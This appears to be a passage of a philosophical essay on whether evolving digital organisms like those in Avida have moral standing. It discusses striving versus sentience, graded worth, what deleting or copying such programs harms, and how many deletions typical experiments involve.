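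Zombies are a poor model for digital organisms, since most of what makes people hesitate about zombies is their humanlike intelligence. But they are a problem for biocentrists. An exact physical duplicate of a human that felt nothing would still breathe, heal, grow and resist death, so it would strive at least as much as a nettle does. Anyone who judges that such a zombie wouldn't matter at all has already judged that striving is not enough.

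### Is feeling as special as it seems?

François Kammerer attacks sentientism from a different direction. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that feeling probably lacks the special importance that people give it. A patient under anaesthetic may still have brain states very like those of pain, but nobody worries about them, because the patient feels nothing. Kammerer accepts that this contrast seems obvious and argues that we shouldn't trust it:

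1. The mind consists entirely of ordinary physical processes.
2. When we attend to our feelings, they do not seem to be physical processes.
3. Either feelings of the kind we seem to have do not exist, or they exist but are very different from how they seem.
4. If they do not exist, nothing can matter because of them.
5. If they are very different from how they seem, we have less reason to trust our impression that they have a unique value.

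The last step is open to question. People can be wrong about what a thing is but right about its importance. Those who thought water was an element still knew that it relieved thirst. But the comparison is imperfect, because they could check what water did, whereas we believe feeling has special value mainly because of how feeling seems. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) defends sentientism against this argument, and Kammerer's *Sentientism Still Under Threat* replies that the defence has three flaws. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) describes the wider debate about consciousness and moral status as "far from settled".

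If Kammerer is right, sentientists lose their main reason for ignoring things that feel nothing, but that doesn't show that striving matters. Kammerer warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides all creatures into those that count and those that don't, and conation could easily become such a property. Among the possible alternatives to sentientism, views based on desire have attracted more support than views based on striving alone. Long and colleagues list Kammerer, the philosopher Nicolas Delon and others as considering or defending the idea that satisfying a desire can matter even if the being that has it isn't conscious.

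One can also defend moral standing without saying that anything is good for the being in question. We might owe an autonomous being respect for its choices even if we could neither benefit nor harm it. Dunnington mentions this argument as a possible escape for biocentrists, but it suits sophisticated agents better, since neither a nettle nor an Avida organism makes choices that anyone could respect. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, examines how autonomy might support moral standing and draws attention to plausible views on which autonomy itself requires consciousness.

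### A ladder of capacities

We can order these views by the least demanding capacity each accepts as enough for moral standing. The order is approximate, since the philosophers define their conditions differently and some hold their views tentatively.

| Capacity | Possible example | Who places the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | A maple; perhaps Zeleny's simulated cell | Goodpaster, Taylor and Attfield, for living things |
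| Flexible pursuit of goals | A bacterium that swims towards sugar | Agar, who interprets goals broadly enough to include simple viruses |
| Desire, without consciousness | A resident of Smallville | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini; Shelly Kagan; Long and colleagues, as a realistic possibility |
| Desire with emotion, without consciousness | A fruit fly, if it is not conscious | Mogensen, tentatively |
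| Conscious desire, without pleasure or pain | A Vulcan | Chalmers, tentatively |
| Desire with experiences that feel good or bad | A dog | Singer, DeGrazia and Veit |

Basl rejects the two lowest thresholds without choosing a higher one, and Kammerer doubts that there is a single threshold to find.

An evolved Avida organism doesn't clearly reach even the lowest rung, because it copies itself but does not maintain itself. Someone who thinks reproduction is enough for conation could add a rung for it at the bottom, but computer viruses would then be on it too. A thing also need not reach the lower rungs before the higher ones. A resident of Smallville may want to hold a party while doing nothing to keep itself in existence, so a program could reach the level of desire without striving in the biocentrist's sense.

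## How much would such value weigh, and what would harm a digital organism?

Even if the argument succeeds and some digital organism matters for its own sake because it strives, anyone who wants to consider its interests still needs to know how much they count and what harms it. The second question is easy to answer for a nettle but harder for a digital organism, because people can pause it, copy it, delete it and restore it.

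### Equal or graded standing

Taylor thought that all organisms have equal inherent worth. *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* notes that he meant individual organisms, not species. If an Avida organism qualified on the same terms, it would have as much inherent worth as a wolf or a person. *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value* describes such equality as tempting because racism, sexism and other unjust discrimination have made people rightly suspicious of rankings.

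Gene Spitler objected that, on Taylor's view, killing wildflowers would be as bad as killing people. Taylor defended his outlook against this charge, and he let human interests take priority in many conflicts. According to Anderson's paper on species equality, Taylor even thought that "maintaining a high level of culture" could justify sacrificing the most basic interests of other species. French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, argues that Taylor and the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess both resort to ranking species when interests conflict.

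Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?*, partly defends them. A soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life need not think the enemy inferior, and the same goes for someone who kills a bear in self-defence. But this defence doesn't cover killing for the sake of culture, since nobody may kill a person to make room for a concert hall.

Schmidtz has a different objection to equality. Vegetarians usually think it is worse to kill a cow than a potato, and if the two have equal standing, vegetarians are wrong. Schmidtz thinks it is a mistake to conclude that all organisms matter equally because they share one morally important property, since some may have others. A cow and a potato both pursue their own good, but the cow can also feel. Taylor thought that ranking organisms by such capacities begs the question, and he put human rationality on a par with a cheetah's speed. Schmidtz replies that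 it is just as arbitrary to value only the capacities that all living things share.

If he is right, moral standing can come in degrees. Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, accepts that all living things have inherent worth but argues that its level depends on their capacities and that only humans need have rights. French ranks creatures by vulnerability, because those with more complex capacities can suffer more kinds of loss. Schmidtz replies that losing a capacity matters only if the capacity itself matters, so vulnerability adds nothing to the ranking. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that a theory with many degrees of standing may suit artificial and hybrid life better than one with a few fixed classes.

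On any of these graded views, an Avida organism would rank very low, since it copies itself but doesn't feel or repair anything. Schmidtz doubts that even viruses have moral standing, though he says destroying a living thing for no good reason is, at best, like vandalism. However, we can't tell from a low rank how many such organisms would together outweigh a mouse.

### Do felt interests always win?

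John Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* argues that legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests, which a thing has because it is organised towards ends. This implies that no number of teleo interests could outweigh a legitimate psychological one. Basl also argues that conflicts between the two are rare, because people mostly use machines for the ends they were built for.

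His first case is voluntary sterilisation. It frustrates a person's teleo interest in working reproductive organs to satisfy their preference not to have children, and it is morally permissible. But both interests belong to the same person, who is entitled to trade one for the other, so the case doesn't show that one being's preferences outrank another being's teleo interests.

The second case avoids this problem. Biologists grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn something important about the origins of plant life. Basl assumes that this has no harmful side effects and judges it permissible. He concludes that even a huge number of teleo interests can't outweigh a legitimate psychological interest.

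A biocentrist might deny that the experiment is permissible and object that Basl has assumed what he needed to prove. Basl concedes that any thought experiment on this subject will beg the question. He adds that he can say little to people who fundamentally disagree with him about the value of such research.

Someone can agree about the trees without accepting his conclusion. Perhaps felt interests outweigh any number of trees. Or perhaps each tree has a little weight, but a million still weigh less than the knowledge. The two explanations give the same answer for a million trees but could differ for a trillion, which matters a great deal for programs that reproduce in enormous numbers.

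Basl's rule also applies only to legitimate interests, so it doesn't cover wanton destruction. He replies that few people want to destroy a million trees or computers for no reason, and that doing so would usually be wrong on other grounds. That is true of trees, because their loss affects people and animals. But deleting an unwanted Avida population out of boredom would harm nobody else, so the organisms' own interests might be the only reason not to do it.

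### What counts as one digital organism?

What harms the Avida organism that evolved to perform EQU depends on what the organism is. Olson's candidates include the program, which can be stored in many places in memory at once, and a single running process. The thing with interests could also be the whole lineage of ancestors and descendants.

Shiller (2026) meets a similar difficulty in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts how many AI systems will have traits that make them candidates for moral consideration. Such systems can move between machines, and people can clone them or split them into separate versions, so it is unclear how to count them. One alternative is to measure total computation, which avoids the question of identity. This would work badly for Avida, because an organism that needed twice as many instructions to copy itself would count for twice as much,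 although it would be worse at reproducing.

Ideas about death may help identify what a digital organism is, because whatever ends when an organism dies is a good candidate for the organism itself. Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, treats life as a process and death as its irreversible end. Putting an animal in a blender leaves all its molecules but destroys their organisation. When a digital organism dies, the only physical change is in the memory that encoded it. Gershenson writes that once the bits in that memory are gone, the organism survives only in the observer.

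He also shows that each definition of life implies its own definition of death. If life is self-production, an organism dies when it can no longer produce itself, whereas if life is computation, it dies when it stops computing. In Avida, a mutant that can't copy itself may go on running its code, which would make it dead by the first definition but alive by the second. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* describes settings under which Avida removes an organism that has run 2,000 instructions without completing a copy.

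The word "irreversible" is hard to apply to anything that people can rebuild. Gershenson asks whether an artificial cell has died at all if we can recreate its organisation.

### Pausing, copying and deleting

The table shows what five treatments would do to the EQU organism.

| Treatment | Program | Running process | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing its whole world | Unharmed | Stops, but can resume | Delayed |
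| Copying it into another world | Unharmed | Continues, while a second one starts | Gains a branch |
| Deleting it and restoring it from a backup | Unharmed | Ends, or merely stops, depending on what counts as the same process | Barely affected |
| Deleting one of many identical copies | Unharmed | Ends | Barely affected |
| Ending its whole world without a backup | Lost, unless a copy exists elsewhere | Ends, along with all the others | Ends |

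Digital organisms are routinely paused. Avida-ED, a teaching version of Avida, has a "Freezer" that stores single organisms and whole populated dishes (Pennock, *Avida-ED Quick Start User Manual*). Pausing the whole world wouldn't set the EQU organism back relative to its competitors, but pausing it alone would, because its neighbours would keep reproducing and might overwrite it. If nobody ever restarts a paused world, the result for its organisms is the same as deletion. On Gershenson's definition, whether they died when the world stopped could depend on whether anyone was later able to restart it.

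Being copied by a researcher seems to benefit a digital organism because its activity is directed towards making copies, although its own copying instructions do nothing in this case. The lineage gains a branch whether the organism or the researcher makes the copy. It is much less clear that the original organism gains anything, which again raises doubt about whether a program benefits from reproducing at all.

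Suppose a researcher deletes a digital organism while it is halfway through copying its genome, then restores it from a backup. If the backup contains only the organism's instructions, it starts again and loses its half-finished offspring. If the backup also contains the numbers in its registers, its place in the code and the unfinished offspring, it continues exactly as it would have after a pause. The only difference is where the data were stored in the meantime. Anyone who thinks pausing is harmless therefore has little reason to think that deletion followed by an exact restoration is harmful.

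The candidates differ most clearly when one of many identical copies is deleted. If the organism is a program, the deletion does nothing to it, but if it is a process, the deletion ends it, and the remaining copies no more make up for that than a surviving twin would. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel observe that the ease of copying software might make each instance less valuable, but they find the idea troubling because people might extend it to human workers whose skills others share. That danger seems small here, because two workers with the same skills still have different lives, whereas two new copies of an Avida organism might differ only in their location.

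Something good for a process can also be bad for its lineage. *Suicidal selection* used Avida to study organisms that kill themselves, and reports that this behaviour can evolve solely because it helps their relatives. Preventing one of these deaths would keep a process running at the expense of its lineage. A biocentrist would have to decide whether the organism's striving serves the individual or the lineage, and Taylor would presumably say the individual.

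That answer also affects how bad it is to end a world. If only individuals have standing, ending a world of 3,600 organisms is as bad as 3,600 separate deletions, and the end of the lineage adds no further harm.

### How many deletions are there in an experiment?

Routine research with Avida involves far more deletions than that. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, compared different designs for the organisms' programming language and virtual processor. We can estimate the number of deletions for each design:

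1. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms. Once a population is full, each birth means a deletion, as *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* explains.
2. The populations ran for 12,423 generations on average. If 3,600 organisms die in each generation, that makes about 44.7 million deletions per population.
3. The researchers ran 200 populations in each of seven environments, or 1,400 populations. That makes about 62.6 billion deletions.

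They tested more than 20 designs, so the whole study involved over a trillion deletions.

Suppose each deletion has a billionth of the moral weight of a mouse's death. The 63 billion deletions involved in testing one design would then be as bad as killing about 63 mice, which an ethics committee would want to know about. If the weight were a trillionth, the total would be about a sixteenth of one mouse's death. Nobody has proposed a way to choose between these figures. Most of the Swiss committee called the weight of a single microbe negligible, but even if the same is true of a single digital organism, the combined weight of 63 billion might not be negligible.

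Bacteria raise the same problem. A dense culture holds roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so a laboratory that sterilises a small glass of it kills about as many organisms as died when Bryson and Ofria tested one design. A biocentrist who adds up tiny moral weights has to worry about both, or explain why a bacterium has less moral weight than an Avida organism, which would be a surprising result.

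The total would be smaller if weight didn't add up across identical copies, so that only the loss of a program's last copy counted. We can estimate the effect from the mutation rates in Lenski and colleagues' experiment. An organism with 60 instructions would pass on an exact copy of its genome with this probability:

(399/400)⁶⁰ × (19/20)² ≈ 0.78

The first term is the chance that no instruction changes, and the second is the chance that the copy neither gains nor loses one. About 22% of births would therefore produce a program different from the parent's. If Bryson and Ofria's organisms had mutated at this rate, there would have been at most 14 billion different programs for each design, and the total would have fallen from 63 mice to at most 14.

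This reduction is smaller than one might expect because an evolving population constantly produces new variants. We could reduce the total much further by counting programs that differ in one unimportant instruction as the same, but we would then need to say how different two programs must be to count separately. If only whole lineages mattered, each design would involve 1,400 losses, one for each population the researchers eventually shut down.

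There are other reasons to distrust the total of 63 mice. Each deletion made room for a birth, so anyone who counts the deaths as losses must explain why the births aren't gains. The researchers also didn't choose which organisms would die, although they set up the world in which the deaths happened. When the run was over, they directly ended at most 3,600 organisms in each population, less than one in 12,000 of all the deletions. Basl would say that this arithmetic doesn't matter, because the researchers had a legitimate interest in what they were learning.

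### What researchers might owe their creations

In *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey made an early call for ethical guidelines on artificial life research. They planned to work out a threshold at which artificial life would become morally considerable. If there were good reasons to take its interests seriously, they wrote, ethics committees might need to review some experiments, as they already do for animal research. If there were none yet, ethicists could keep a "watching brief" and check periodically whether anything had changed.

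They also noticed a problem with the principle of replacement, which is that scientists should use models instead of animals where they can. A sufficiently complex model might itself deserve moral consideration. The calculation above shows how this problem could arise even with simple programs. If each digital organism had a billionth of the moral weight of a mouse, replacing 50 mice with 63 billion digital organisms would make things worse. Most people would take this as evidence that the weight is smaller, or that it can't be summed across organisms.

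Thiel and colleagues are mainly concerned with suffering. They draw on the book of Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein* to argue that anyone who creates sentient beings must avoid or at least minimise the suffering that results. This argument gives researchers no guidance about an organism that strives but can't suffer.

Deplazes-Zemp suggested a broader duty: scientists may have a special responsibility towards organisms they create. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that anyone who creates or looks after a morally considerable being, including a pet owner, has special obligations to it because they chose to put it in a vulnerable and dependent position without its consent. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) had already argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people would probably owe additional duties to humanlike AIs they had created.

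An Avida organism depends on its creators, who supply its memory and processor time. But special obligations can only strengthen a moral claim that a being already has, not create one. It is also hard to say what caring for such an organism would involve. A researcher could protect one organism from being overwritten, but that would leave less room for its neighbours' offspring, and if every organism were protected, the population would stop evolving.

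*The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) also offers a reason to value artificial life that doesn't depend on the interests of single organisms. Schwitzgebel imagines that explorers find microbes in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. Few people feel guilty about killing bacteria with antibiotics, but most would hesitate to wipe out the life on Europa. Some of this hesitation comes from scientific curiosity, so he sets that aside by comparing two universes, one with only a sterile planet and one with only a planet that has simple life. He thinks the second is better. If so, he suggests, an artificial ecosystem might one day be intricate enough to deserve preservation for its own sake too.

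In the comments, Garret Merriam denied that the planet with life would be any better, arguing that things can only be valuable to or for someone. Schwitzgebel replied that well-informed people who reflected for long enough would probably come to value complex systems for more than their usefulness. Merriam has no particular reason to accept this prediction about what people would conclude.

Another reader suggested that alien microbes would be valuable because they are rare. We would happily kill a few as samples, since the rest could grow back, but we wouldn't kill them all, and by the thousandth inhabited planet we might care much less. Schwitzgebel agreed that rarity is probably important but doubted that it fully explains the microbes' value.

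The willingness to take samples suggests that the comparison supports the value of an ecosystem or a lineage more than that of a single microbe. In Avida's case, this gives little reason to regret the billions of deletions during a run, but some reason to regret losing the only copy of a remarkable world. Researchers could avoid most of that loss by saving the population before they shut it down. A saved world that nobody runs again would preserve what was valuable if the value lay in the programs themselves, but not if it lay in their activity, such as their striving.
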